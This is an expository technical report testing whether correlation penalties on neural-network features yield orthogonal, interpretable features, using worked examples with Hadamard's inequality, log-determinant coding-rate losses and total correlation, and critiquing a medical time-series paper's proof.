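# Does penalising correlation between learned features make them orthogonal and interpretable?

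## The claim and the terms it uses

A neural network turns an input such as a photograph, a sentence or a heart recording into lists of numbers, from which it computes its output. Engineers design the training, but they do not decide what each number, or learned feature, will stand for. Many training methods add a term that penalises correlation between features, meaning their tendency to rise and fall together. Some papers argue that this term makes the features orthogonal and therefore interpretable. That claim is partly right. The penalty can bring correlations close to zero, and zero correlation is one exact sense of "orthogonal". But it does not determine which features the network learns or ensure that any of them means something to a person.

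### Units, activations and features

A unit is one coordinate of a learned representation. It is a function that assigns a number to each input, and that number is the unit's activation on the input. The table gives the activations of two invented units on five photographs of a tomato, along with the sums used in the definitions.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus its mean | Unit 2 minus its mean | Product of the two deviations |
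|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |

The mean of a unit is its average activation, 2 for unit 1 and 4 for unit 2. Its variance is the average squared deviation from that mean, 2 for unit 1 and 8 for unit 2. The covariance of the two units is the average of the products in the last column, 3.2. It is positive because the units tend to rise above their means and fall below them on the same photographs.

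Covariance depends on scale. Halving all of unit 2's activations reduces the covariance to 1.6, although the two units move together exactly as before. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances removes the scale and gives the correlation: 3.2 / √(2 × 8) = 0.8. A correlation always lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying either unit's activations by a positive number leaves this one at 0.8.

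The covariance matrix of a layer has the covariance of units i and j in row i and column j, so the variances lie along its diagonal. The correlation matrix R is the covariance matrix after each unit is scaled to variance 1. Its diagonal entries are all 1, and for the tomato units both off-diagonal entries are 0.8.

Suppose the tomato gets redder in equal steps from photograph A to photograph E. Redness is then a factor, a property that varies in the data, and unit 1 tracks it. Unit 2 mostly rises with redness too, but its values for photographs B and D are out of order. The definitions don't require the units in a network to match the factors in the data.

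A feature is a unit or direction that someone proposes a person can interpret, though the proposal may be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reserves the word for structures that predict a concept and causally affect its expression. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any subspace of a representation and treats its interpretability as an empirical question. The second usage suits this report's question better because it doesn't settle by definition whether a feature is interpretable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is similarly cautious, saying that a sparse autoencoder (a model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions taken from a large learned set) "is best viewed as a feature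 proposal".

A direction is the vector of weights a unit uses to read from or write to a layer. If a unit takes 0.6 times one value in the layer below plus 0.8 times another, its reading direction is (0.6, 0.8). Directions are fixed once training ends, but correlations also depend on the inputs. Two units with perpendicular reading directions can still be correlated if the values they read are correlated.

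This report distinguishes correlation penalties from direction penalties. *Minimizing Chebyshev Prototype Risk Magically Mitigates the Perils of Overfitting* (Dean and Sarkar, 2024) describes one of each. DeCov, a correlation penalty, sums the squared covariances between activations. OrthoReg, a direction penalty, sums the squared cosines of the angles between units' weight vectors, regardless of the units' activations.

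### The correlation penalty and its purpose

The generic correlation penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of the correlation matrix:

P = Σ Rᵢⱼ², summed over all pairs with i ≠ j.

For the tomato units, P = 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Squaring makes negative correlations count as much as positive ones, and P reaches zero only when every pair of units has correlation zero. During training, the program computes R from a batch of inputs, multiplies P by a chosen weight and adds the result to the main loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to lower the total.

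Many versions use covariances instead. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015) introduced DeCov, which is half the sum of the squared off-diagonal covariances of a hidden layer. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) divides the sum by the number of units and applies the penalty to a network that learns from pairs of altered copies of the same image. Barlow Twins, a related method, compares unit i on one copy only with unit j on the other. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) points out that units on the same copy may therefore stay correlated.

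A network can lower a covariance penalty by shrinking activations, without making the units less correlated. Halving unit 2's activations, for example, cuts the tomato units' covariance penalty from 20.48 to 5.12 but leaves their correlation at 0.8. Cogswell and colleagues noticed that a network can bring the DeCov penalty to zero by setting all the layer's weights to zero. Bardes and colleagues guard against this with a separate term that penalises any unit whose standard deviation (the square root of its variance) falls below 1. Shrinking activations doesn't change a penalty on R, but if a unit is dead, meaning its activation is the same on every input, its variance is zero and its correlation with anything is undefined.

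Designers want the penalty mainly because it discourages redundancy. Two units with correlation 1 carry the same information up to scale and offset, so one is wasted. Cogswell and colleagues trace the idea that a representation should avoid redundancy to Barlow's 1961 work on perception, and it still motivates new methods. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) borrows it from the theory of sensory neurons, and *Coevolving Representations in Joint Image-Feature Diffusion* (2026) applies a covariance penalty to the channels of an image generator. In the worst case, all the units learn the same feature. Bardes and colleagues call this "informational collapse" and use their covariance term to prevent it.

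A small experiment in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) shows that dead units and redundant units are separate problems. Oursland trained a layer of 64 units on images of handwritten digits. With the main loss alone, all 64 units died. Adding a term that rewards variance kept every unit alive but left the units redundant, with squared off-diagonal correlations that summed to 1,875. Oursland added the correlation penalty to reduce this redundancy, and it brought the sum down to 29. The largest possible sum for 64 units is 64 × 63 = 4,032, so the typical correlation between two units fell from about 0.68 to about 0.08.

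The other early motive was to improve accuracy on new data. Cogswell and colleagues built a training set of paired digits in which a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, a link absent from the test set. With DeCov, the network's test accuracy on the right digit rose from 96.75% to 97.99%. Dean and Sarkar observe that almost all methods in this family are based on the idea that decorrelated features help test performance. Neither a lower P nor a higher accuracy measures interpretability, which is a further claim.

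### A working meaning of "interpretable"

To check such a claim one needs a meaning for "interpretable" that an experiment could contradict. Barez and colleagues give a convenient example: a unit whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue", which stays near zero otherwise, and which shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts when a researcher manipulates it. Their example contains three conditions, and together these make a usable definition. A unit is interpretable if

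- it tracks one factor;
- a person or a model can describe when it fires, well enough to predict its activation on new inputs;
- changing its activation has the effect that the description implies.

The first condition excludes what Barez and colleagues call polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A unit that fires on both tomatoes and tax law may be useful to the network, and could be correctly described as responding to "tomatoes or tax law", but it does not track one factor.

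Scores exist for the second and third conditions. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a paper on automatically describing features in language models, uses three tests. The first checks whether examples generated from a description activate the feature. The second uses another model to judge whether the description matches inputs known to activate the feature. The third compares text that the model being studied writes while researchers amplify the feature with text it writes while they suppress it, and checks which text the description fits. An overly broad description scores poorly on the first test because many of the examples generated from it don't activate the feature.

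The third condition is needed because a description can predict a unit's activation even if the unit doesn't do what the description suggests. Joshi and colleagues give an example from BERT, an early language model. A simple classifier could identify a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. Yet when other researchers removed the information that such classifiers rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, so it apparently made little use of that information. Joshi and colleagues also cite work in which automatic descriptions scored well even on random structure, so a good description score alone is weak evidence.

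Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use coherent concepts for which people have no words. The working meaning excludes a unit that tracks such a concept, because the unit meets the first condition but fails the second, at least until someone finds a way to describe the concept.

### The argument in six premises

An explicit version of the argument from zero correlation to interpretability comes from medicine. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fingerprints for Medical Time Series with Redundancy-Constrained Information Maximization*, train a network to compress recordings of the heart, the brain or bodily movement into a small fixed set of vectors, eight in their main experiments, which they call fingerprint tokens. The tokens play the part of units in the argument, although each is a vector and not a single number. One part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction of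 the recording. The other part, which Li and colleagues call the diversity loss, is

−½ log det(I + c F′ᵀF′),

where F′ holds the tokens, I is the identity matrix, c is a positive constant and det is the determinant, a single number computed from a square matrix. The quantity without its minus sign is the total coding rate. It grows as the tokens spread out in different directions.

This formula differs from P but is closely related to it. If the length of each token is fixed, the diversity loss is lowest when all inner products between different tokens are zero, just as P is lowest when all correlations between different units are zero. Oursland makes the same connection starting from the correlation penalty, presenting it as a stand-in for the off-diagonal part of a log-determinant.

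The central step is Lemma 3.2, where Li and colleagues state that the total coding rate is "maximized (and redundancy minimized) if and only if" the tokens' covariance matrix is diagonal, meaning that its off-diagonal entries are all zero. They add that minimising the diversity loss "under a fixed energy constraint is equivalent to enforcing pairwise orthogonality", which they write as ⟨f′ᵢ, f′ⱼ⟩ ≈ 0 for i ≠ j, where the angle brackets denote the inner product of two tokens. "Fixed energy" means that each token's variance stays constant.

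Put in terms of units and features, the whole argument runs as follows.

1. The penalty lowers total correlation, a measure of the dependence among units that is zero exactly when they are jointly independent.
2. For Gaussian units, total correlation depends only on a ratio of determinants: the determinant that the covariance matrix would have with its off-diagonal entries set to zero, divided by the determinant that it actually has.
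3. By Hadamard's inequality, a theorem about determinants, this ratio is smallest when the covariance matrix is diagonal.
4. A diagonal covariance matrix means that the features are pairwise orthogonal.
5. Orthogonal features each capture one independent factor.
6. Features that each capture one independent factor are interpretable.

Premises 1 to 4 come from Lemma 3.2, the theorem before it and the proofs in the appendix. The Gaussian condition in premise 2 is explicit there. No theorem supports premises 5 and 6, which Li and colleagues express in the surrounding text. In the abstract they write that each token "is encouraged to capture an independent factor of variation", and in their list of contributions they present the tokens as "a transparent and clinically interpretable alternative" to ordinary embeddings. They sometimes hedge, writing of a potential to isolate distinct physiological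 states, but after an experiment on synthetic signals they conclude more firmly that the orthogonality constraint drives the model to isolate independent factors.

The proof of the lemma, in Appendix A.2, changes the meaning of "orthogonal" at premise 4. Li and colleagues first show that total correlation is lowest when the covariance matrix is diagonal. They then state that, for data with mean zero, each off-diagonal entry equals the expected inner product of two tokens, meaning its average over all recordings. A diagonal matrix therefore makes all these averages zero, which they call "orthogonality in expectation". Next, they hold the variances fixed and describe the determinant as a volume that is largest when the vectors are orthogonal. They conclude that ⟨f′ᵢ, f′ⱼ⟩ ≈ 0, without the expectation. They add no premise about how far the inner product varies from its average, which can be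 zero even if the inner product is well above zero on half of the recordings and equally far below it on the rest.

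## Hadamard's inequality and the determinant as a volume

Premise 3 is essentially correct. It rests on a theorem that Jacques Hadamard published in 1893. Li and colleagues misdescribe the theorem's geometry and leave out a condition, but both mistakes are easy to fix. More importantly, the theorem compares only covariance matrices with the same variances. If the variances can change, the determinant can grow while the correlations stay the same.

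### The inequality and its proof

The determinant of a matrix with two rows and two columns is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. The tomato units have variances 2 and 8 and covariance 3.2, so the determinant of their covariance matrix is 2 × 8 − 3.2² = 5.76. The diagonal entries alone multiply to 16. Hadamard's inequality extends this comparison to any number of units K. If S is the covariance matrix, then

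det S ≤ S₁₁ × S₂₂ × … × S_KK.

The inequality holds for all positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues are the stretching factors. Each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the variance of a weighted sum of the units and so can't be negative. The inequality therefore holds for every covariance matrix.

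The proof is shortest for the correlation matrix R. It uses the standard facts that the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries and multiply to give its determinant.

1. The diagonal of R consists of K ones, so its eigenvalues add up to K and their average is 1.
2. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the average of K non-negative numbers is at least the K-th root of their product, with equality only if all the numbers are the same.
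3. The product of the eigenvalues is therefore at most 1, which means that det R ≤ 1. The diagonal entries of R also multiply to 1, so this is Hadamard's inequality for R.
4. Equality requires every eigenvalue to be 1. A symmetric matrix with only that eigenvalue leaves all vectors unchanged, so it is the identity matrix, and all the correlations are zero.

For the tomato units the eigenvalues of R are 1.8 and 0.2. Their average is 1 and their product is 0.36.

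To get from R back to S, multiply each row and each column by the standard deviation of its unit. This multiplies the determinant by every unit's variance:

det S = (product of the variances) × det R.

Since det R is at most 1, the inequality for S follows. In the example, det S = 16 × 0.36 = 5.76. If no variance is zero, the ratio of determinants in premise 2 is 1 / det R.

### The volume picture

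The inequality also has a geometric interpretation. Each unit's deviations from its mean form a centred activation vector with one entry per photograph. This vector is (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) for unit 1 and (−2, −4, 2, 0, 4) for unit 2. Their lengths are √10 and √40, and their inner product is 16. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore 16 / (√10 × √40) = 0.8, which equals the correlation between the units. For any two units that vary, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between their centred activation vectors.

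The angle here is about 37 degrees, and the two vectors span a parallelogram of area 12. Perpendicular vectors of the same lengths would span a rectangle of area 20. The ratio of the squared areas is 144 / 400 = 0.36, which is the determinant of R. Three units span a slanted box, and K units span its K-dimensional counterpart, a parallelotope. When every vector is scaled to length 1, det R is the square of the volume. Hadamard's inequality states that a box with given edge lengths has the largest volume when its edges are perpendicular. The inequality applies to any vectors, and *From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) uses it on the derivatives of a decoder instead of on activations.

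Li and colleagues misidentify the vectors that span the parallelotope. In their proof, they describe the square root of det S as the volume of the parallelotope "spanned by the covariance eigenvectors", and claim that maximising this volume forces "the vectors to be orthogonal". But the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are orthogonal whatever the correlations are (or can be chosen to be, if some eigenvalues coincide), so a penalty isn't needed to make them orthogonal. The penalty can instead change the angles between the units' activation vectors.

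Valpola (2014), in *From Neural PCA to Deep Unsupervised Learning*, correctly describes the determinant as the squared volume of a cuboid whose sides lie along the eigenvectors, each as long as the standard deviation of the data in that direction. For the tomato units, scaled to variance 1, this cuboid is a rectangle with sides of about 1.34 and 0.45. Its area is 0.6, the same as that of the parallelogram with two sides of length 1 at an angle of 37 degrees. When the correlation changes, the cuboid's side lengths change but its angles stay right angles. The proof therefore needs the box of activation vectors, where the lengths stay fixed and the angles change with the correlation, so that perpendicular sides mean uncorrelated units.

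### The equality condition and dead units

The slip about equality concerns dead units. Li and colleagues state Hadamard's inequality for every positive semidefinite matrix and add that equality holds "if and only if" the matrix is diagonal. Here is a counterexample with three units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

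Unit 3 is dead, so its variance is 0, which makes the product of the diagonal entries 0. Its row of zeros makes the determinant 0 too. The two sides are therefore equal even though units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5. A layer with one dead unit and 63 identical live ones would also pass this test for equality.

The correct condition is that, if every variance is positive, equality holds only for a diagonal matrix. The error barely affects the later part of the proof, where Li and colleagues set all the variances to the same constant, because no unit is dead as long as that constant is positive. It matters more to anyone using the determinant test on a trained network, because training can leave units dead, as it did with all 64 in Oursland's experiment with the main loss alone.

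### Why the variances must stay fixed

Since det S is the product of the variances times det R, a network can raise it by making the units less correlated or by making their activations larger. Multiplying one unit's activations by 10 multiplies det S by 100 without changing any correlation. Two units with variance 100 and covariance 50 have a determinant of 7,500, compared with 1 for two uncorrelated units with variance 1. A larger determinant therefore indicates lower correlation only if the variances are the same in both cases. According to Lemma 3.2, the total coding rate is maximal if and only if the covariance matrix is diagonal. This is true only under the "fixed energy constraint", which does not appear until the lemma's next sentence.

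Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log det S = (sum of the log variances) + log det R.

Oursland's two penalty terms follow this split. The variance term rewards a larger first part, which falls towards minus infinity as a unit dies. The other term replaces log det R with squared correlations.

Fixing only the determinant of a matrix, or only its scale, can still let one direction nearly vanish. In *Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE*, Qiao and Mahdavi (2026) adapt language models by training several small add-on modules that share one projection matrix A, with a log-determinant penalty to keep the directions of A from collapsing. The penalty acts on weights rather than activations, but the arithmetic is the same. They consider a matrix with eigenvalues ε and 1/ε. If ε = 0.01, the eigenvalues are 0.01 and 100, and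 the determinant is 1, as it is for the identity matrix, yet one direction has almost vanished. Fixing only the sum of the eigenvalues doesn't prevent this either, since 0.01 and 1.99 add up to 2, as the identity matrix's eigenvalues do.

Controlling both does help. Qiao and Mahdavi prove that if r eigenvalues add up to r, the smallest is at least the determinant times ((r − 1)/r)^(r − 1). The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always add up to the number of units, so the bound applies to R. For the tomato units it gives 0.36 × ½ = 0.18, close to the true smallest eigenvalue of 0.2. With many units, the factor multiplying the determinant approaches 0.37. This makes Hadamard's inequality more useful in practice, because a network will rarely reach det R = 1 exactly, but if det R is even moderately close to 1, no unit is nearly a weighted sum of the others.

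Qiao and Mahdavi leave the scale of A free in their own training. They note that the log-determinant can then rise because A's scale grows or because its shape changes, and that only the shape reflects how evenly A spreads over its directions. They therefore use measures that ignore scale to check that the shape improves.

Valpola instead builds the preferred scale into the loss. Each eigenvalue λ of the covariance matrix adds a penalty of λ − log λ − 1, which is zero at λ = 1 and positive elsewhere. The loss therefore penalises inflating the activations, and it becomes infinite if they collapse. The eigenvalues of R average 1, so for R the penalties sum to −log det R.

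### The total coding rate loss

The diversity loss of Li and colleagues, −½ log det(I + c F′ᵀF′), adds the identity matrix I before taking the determinant, unlike −½ log det R. The formula comes from *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (Yu, Chan and colleagues, 2020), where it measures how much space a set of feature vectors fills. Entropy is the usual measure, but it is not well defined for continuous data confined to a lower-dimensional subspace, where the determinant of the covariance matrix is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Yu and colleagues instead estimate the bits per vector needed to record the vectors with an average error of at most ε, where a smaller ε means a larger c. One derivation of the formula counts how many balls of radius ε fit into the region that the vectors span.

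Yu and colleagues maximise this coding rate for the whole dataset minus the rates for the separate classes, so that vectors from different classes are uncorrelated while those from the same class remain highly correlated. Li and colleagues keep only the part that spreads vectors out, and apply it to the tokens of a recording instead of to different examples.

Adding the identity makes every diagonal entry of I + c F′ᵀF′ at least 1, even for a token of length zero, so Hadamard's inequality now holds with equality only if all the inner products between tokens are zero. In the three-unit example, adding I to the covariance matrix gives a determinant of 3.75 against a diagonal product of 4, so the correlation between units 1 and 2 is visible again. *ReduNet* (2021) contains a more general inequality for groups of vectors, in which the coding rate of the whole is at most the sum of the groups'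 rates, with equality when the groups are orthogonal to one another.

The identity also softens the penalty. Suppose all the tokens have length 1, and let G be the matrix of their inner products with zeros on the diagonal. Then

I + c(I + G) = (1 + c) × (I + sG), where s = c / (1 + c).

Up to a constant, the loss is therefore −½ log det of a matrix in which every inner product has shrunk by the factor s. The loss is higher for two identical tokens than for two perpendicular ones, by 0.14 when c = 1 and by 1.96 when c = 100. Without the identity matrix, the difference would be infinite. So at a coarse precision (small c) the loss penalises duplicates only slightly, and it approaches −½ log det R only as c grows.

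Yu and colleagues point out that their objective grows with the scale of the features, so that scale has to be fixed. They either fix the total squared length of each class's vectors or scale every vector to length 1.

*A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction* (2024) states that log det(I + αZZᵀ) equals log det(I + αZᵀZ) for any matrix Z and positive α. The loss is therefore the same whether one compares the columns of the matrix or its rows, and only the smaller set can become fully perpendicular. Li and colleagues have eight tokens in a space of 128 dimensions, so the tokens can all be perpendicular. But if a designer applies the loss to 100 units on a batch of 64 inputs, with the total squared length fixed, then at the optimum the 64 input vectors are perpendicular to one another and at least some of the 100 units' vectors are not.

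### From the log-determinant to squared correlations

The log-determinant and the penalty P from the previous section look unrelated, but for small correlations they are nearly the same up to a factor. Write each eigenvalue of R as 1 + δ. Since log det R is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, and log(1 + δ) is approximately δ − δ²/2 for small δ,

−½ log det R ≈ −½ (sum of the δ) + ¼ (sum of the δ²).

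The eigenvalues average 1, so the δ add up to zero and the first sum disappears. The sum of the δ² equals the sum of all the squared entries of R − I, which is P. P counts each pair of units twice, so

−½ log det R ≈ P/4 = ½ × (sum of the squared correlations, each pair counted once).

*Self-Supervised Learning via Maximum Entropy Coding* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a related expansion of the total coding rate to train image networks. The exact log-determinant is slow to compute for large matrices, but in the paper's comparisons the first four terms of the series came within 0.5% of it and were more than 50 times faster to compute. The paper also shows that stopping after the second term gives essentially the Barlow Twins objective, including its squared correlations.

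Liu and colleagues state that their version of the series converges only if the spectral norm is below 1. The series for R converges only if every δ lies between −1 and 1, so the largest eigenvalue must be below 2. Small individual correlations don't guarantee this, because many of them can add up in one direction. The table compares the exact value with the approximation for layers in which every pair of units has the same correlation.

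| Units | Correlation of each pair | det R | −½ log det R | Half the sum of squared correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.405 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 4.0 | 24.75 |

For two units, the approximation is good at a correlation of 0.1 and tolerable at 0.5, but at 0.9 it gives only about half the true value. For 100 units, it is already poor at 0.01 and about six times too high at 0.1. At 0.1, R has one eigenvalue of 10.9 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.9. The large eigenvalue contributes 24.5 of the approximation's total of 24.75, but its δ of 9.9 is far outside the range where the series converges. Adding the next term makes the approximation worse, taking the total to about −137.

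The expansion may also fail at the correlations that real penalties produce. Oursland's penalty left 64 units with squared off-diagonal correlations summing to 29, a root-mean-square correlation of about 0.08 per pair. With that sum, the largest deviation δ could be as small as 0.67 or as large as 5.3. One would need the eigenvalues to know whether the expansion holds for that layer.

So the two penalties have the same optimum but differ in which departures from it they penalise most. Valpola notes that a squared penalty treats eigenvalues of 0 and 2 alike, although 0 means that a direction has collapsed and 2 is harmless by comparison. For two units with a correlation of 0.99, the log-determinant loss pushes the correlation down about 50 times as hard as the squared approximation does. For 100 units with a mild common tendency, giving correlations of 0.1, the squared version pushes about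 ten times as hard as the log-determinant loss. A designer therefore has reason to prefer the log-determinant if the concern is near-duplicates, and squared correlations if it is a weak influence common to the whole layer.

### When the optimum is out of reach

Hadamard's inequality compares matrices, some of which may be impossible for a given network and batch. A unit's deviations from its mean add up to zero, so on five photographs the centred activation vectors lie in a four-dimensional space, where at most four live units can be mutually uncorrelated. With a fifth live unit, det R is zero and −½ log det R is infinite for every setting of the weights. More data cannot fix this if 100 units are all weighted sums of the same ten inputs, because their activation vectors span at most ten dimensions. The total coding rate and the squared penalty remain finite in such cases, but their lowest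 attainable values leave some units correlated.

By Hadamard's inequality, a diagonal covariance matrix has a larger determinant than any other covariance matrix with the same positive variances. If a network can produce this matrix, the log-determinant penalty is lowest there. But the main loss may still favour correlated units, and whether training reaches the optimum has to be tested experimentally.

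## Total correlation and what zero correlation leaves out

Premises 1 and 2 assume that the log-determinant penalty measures total correlation, which covers every kind of dependence between units, not only linear correlation. This is true when the units are jointly Gaussian. Otherwise, two units can have zero correlation and still be completely dependent, and removing a correlation between them can make them more dependent.

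### Entropy and total correlation

The entropy of a unit measures how uncertain its activation is before one sees the input. If the unit takes the value a with probability p(a), its entropy is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), summed over all values a.

Natural logarithms give the result in nats. A unit that copies a fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.693 nats, which is one bit. A dead unit has an entropy of 0. The same formula gives the joint entropy of several units when applied to the probabilities of their combinations of values. For continuous activations, a density replaces the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

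Satosi Watanabe introduced total correlation in 1960. For K units z₁, …, z_K it is

TC = H(z₁) + … + H(z_K) − H(z₁, …, z_K).

If two units record the same fair coin flip, their separate entropies add up to 1.386 nats but their joint entropy is only 0.693, so their total correlation (TC), the difference between the two, is 0.693 nats. If they record flips of two independent coins, the joint entropy is also 1.386 and TC is 0. TC is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the probability of every combination of values is the product of the separate probabilities, that is, when the units are jointly independent. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) uses the name multi-information for the same quantity.

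Total correlation is easy to define but hard to estimate. If we treat the five photographs as the whole population, the tomato units from the first section have a total correlation of log 5, or 1.61 nats, because unit 1 has a different activation on each photograph and so determines the activation of unit 2. But any two units with five different values each would get the same score, however unrelated they were. Shlens warns that entropy estimates from finite samples can be severely biased. Cardoso (2022), in *Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry*, considers the necessary density estimates impossible in practice for more than a few units. A formula that needs only covariances is therefore attractive.

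### The Gaussian formula

Units are jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of them follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A Gaussian unit with variance v has an entropy of ½ log(2πe v), and K jointly Gaussian units with covariance matrix S have a joint entropy of ½ log((2πe)^K det S). In the difference between the separate entropies and the joint entropy, the factors of 2πe cancel:

TC = ½ log(S₁₁ × … × S_KK / det S) = −½ log det R.

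This is premise 2. For two jointly Gaussian units with the tomato units' correlation of 0.8, the total correlation is −½ log 0.36 = 0.51 nats. By Hadamard's inequality, it is zero only if all the correlations are zero. The exponent of the Gaussian density contains products of different units only where the inverse of S has off-diagonal entries. If S is diagonal, so is its inverse, and the density splits into one factor per unit. Jointly Gaussian units are therefore independent exactly when they are uncorrelated.

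Two units can be uncorrelated but still dependent, even if each is Gaussian on its own. Let the first unit, x, be Gaussian with mean 0, and let a fair coin decide whether the second equals x or −x. Both units are Gaussian and their correlation is zero, but they always have the same absolute value.

Li and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption as consistent with the coding rate formula. They conclude from their proof that the diversity loss enforces "statistical independence among the latent dimensions". But their loss depends only on reconstruction accuracy and inner products, and neither favours a Gaussian distribution.

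The formula also treats each token as a single number. If token 1 is the vector (a, 0) and token 2 is (0, a), where a is the same Gaussian random variable in both, their inner product is always zero, yet each token determines the other. Measuring dependence between vectors requires comparing every coordinate of one with every coordinate of the other.

Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, do make this comparison. Their network stores several vectors in one sum and retrieves each with its own key. They prove that the total correlation between the retrieved vectors shrinks in proportion to 1/d as the dimension d grows. They too rely on a Gaussian approximation, and they hold the input fixed, so the randomness comes from the choice of keys. The result therefore shows that the retrieval errors are nearly independent, but not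 whether the stored contents vary independently from one image to the next.

### Uncorrelated units that depend on each other

Suppose redness, on a suitable scale, is a Gaussian variable x with mean 0 and variance 1. Let unit 1 be x and unit 2 be x² − 1. Both have mean 0, so their covariance is the average of x(x² − 1) = x³ − x, which is 0 because positive and negative values of x cancel. Yet unit 1 completely determines unit 2. For example, when x is 2 or −2, unit 2 is 3. The Gaussian formula gives a total correlation of 0 for this pair, but the true value is infinite because x is continuous and unit 2 is an exact function of it.

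These are the first two Hermite polynomials, an infinite series that continues with x³ − 3x and x⁴ − 6x² + 3. For a standard Gaussian x, any two of them are uncorrelated. The n-th has variance n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), so dividing it by √(n!) gives variance 1. A layer of 64 units could therefore compute the first 64 polynomials of redness. R would be the identity matrix, the penalty P would be zero and no unit would be dead, but the whole layer would carry information only about redness. The correlation penalty would not discourage this, though the main loss might if the task needs other factors.

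Three or more units can also be dependent when every pair of them is independent. For example, two units could record the tosses of two fair coins, and a third could be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they agree. The four rows of the table are equally likely.

| Coin A | Coin B | A exclusive-or B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In any two columns, each of the four combinations of values appears once, so every pair of units is independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. But any two of the units determine the third. The three units' separate entropies add up to 3 log 2 and their joint entropy is 2 log 2, so the total correlation is log 2, or 0.693 nats.

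The two kinds of dependence need different tests. *Minimum Mutual Information and Non-Gaussianity Through the Maximum Entropy Method* (2012) notes that, under general conditions, two variables are independent exactly when no function of one correlates with any function of the other. The square of unit 1 has a correlation of 1 with x² − 1. For the coins, no function of a single unit reveals the dependence, so two units have to be combined and the result compared with the third.

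### The part that covariances miss

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, argued that principal component analysis, a standard way of removing correlations, "can only impose independence up to the second order", meaning that it removes only the dependence that covariances measure. The remaining dependence has an exact formula that uses negentropy, J, which is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariances minus the distribution's actual entropy. The Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with given covariances, so J is never negative, and it is zero only for a Gaussian.

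1. The entropy of each unit is its Gaussian value minus its negentropy: H(zᵢ) = ½ log(2πe Sᵢᵢ) − J(zᵢ).
2. Likewise, the joint entropy is ½ log((2πe)^K det S) − J(z), where J(z) is the negentropy of all the units together.
3. Subtracting the joint entropy from the sum of the separate ones gives TC = −½ log det R + J(z) − Σ J(zᵢ).

*Independent component analysis* (So, 2022), a set of slides on Comon's paper, gives the decomposition in this form. The first term is the Gaussian formula, and the other two depend on non-Gaussian shape. Cardoso interprets the first term as the total correlation of the best Gaussian approximation to the units, which has the same covariances. A correlation penalty can therefore make this approximation independent without making the units independent.

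The shape terms can have a positive or negative sum, so the Gaussian formula is neither an upper nor a lower bound on total correlation. It is too low for x and x² − 1, and too high for two units that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and agree on three quarters of inputs. The correlation between these two units is 0.5. Each has an entropy of 0.693 nats and their joint entropy is 1.255 nats, so their total correlation is 0.131 nats. The formula gives −½ log 0.75 = 0.144 nats.

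The formula does become a lower bound if each unit is Gaussian on its own, because the J(zᵢ) are then zero and J(z) can't be negative. *Minimum Mutual Information and Non-Gaussianity* uses this by stretching each continuous variable until its distribution is Gaussian. The stretching keeps each variable's values in the same order, so it doesn't change the total correlation, although it may change the correlations. But a lower bound of zero still allows any amount of dependence. For example, x² − 1 still has zero correlation with x after it is stretched, because it still has the same value at x and −x.

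Lowering the correlation can also raise the total correlation, which is a more serious problem for premise 1. Replacing the two plus-or-minus-1 units, a and b, with their sum a + b and their difference a − b gives two uncorrelated units, since the average of (a + b)(a − b) = a² − b² is zero. But whenever the sum is 2 or −2, the difference is 0, and whenever the sum is 0, the difference is 2 or −2. The total correlation of the new units is 0.562 nats, more than four times that of a and b. No invertible linear map that removes the correlation gives a lower total correlation. For example, subtracting half of a from b also removes the correlation, but it raises the total correlation to 0.693 nats.

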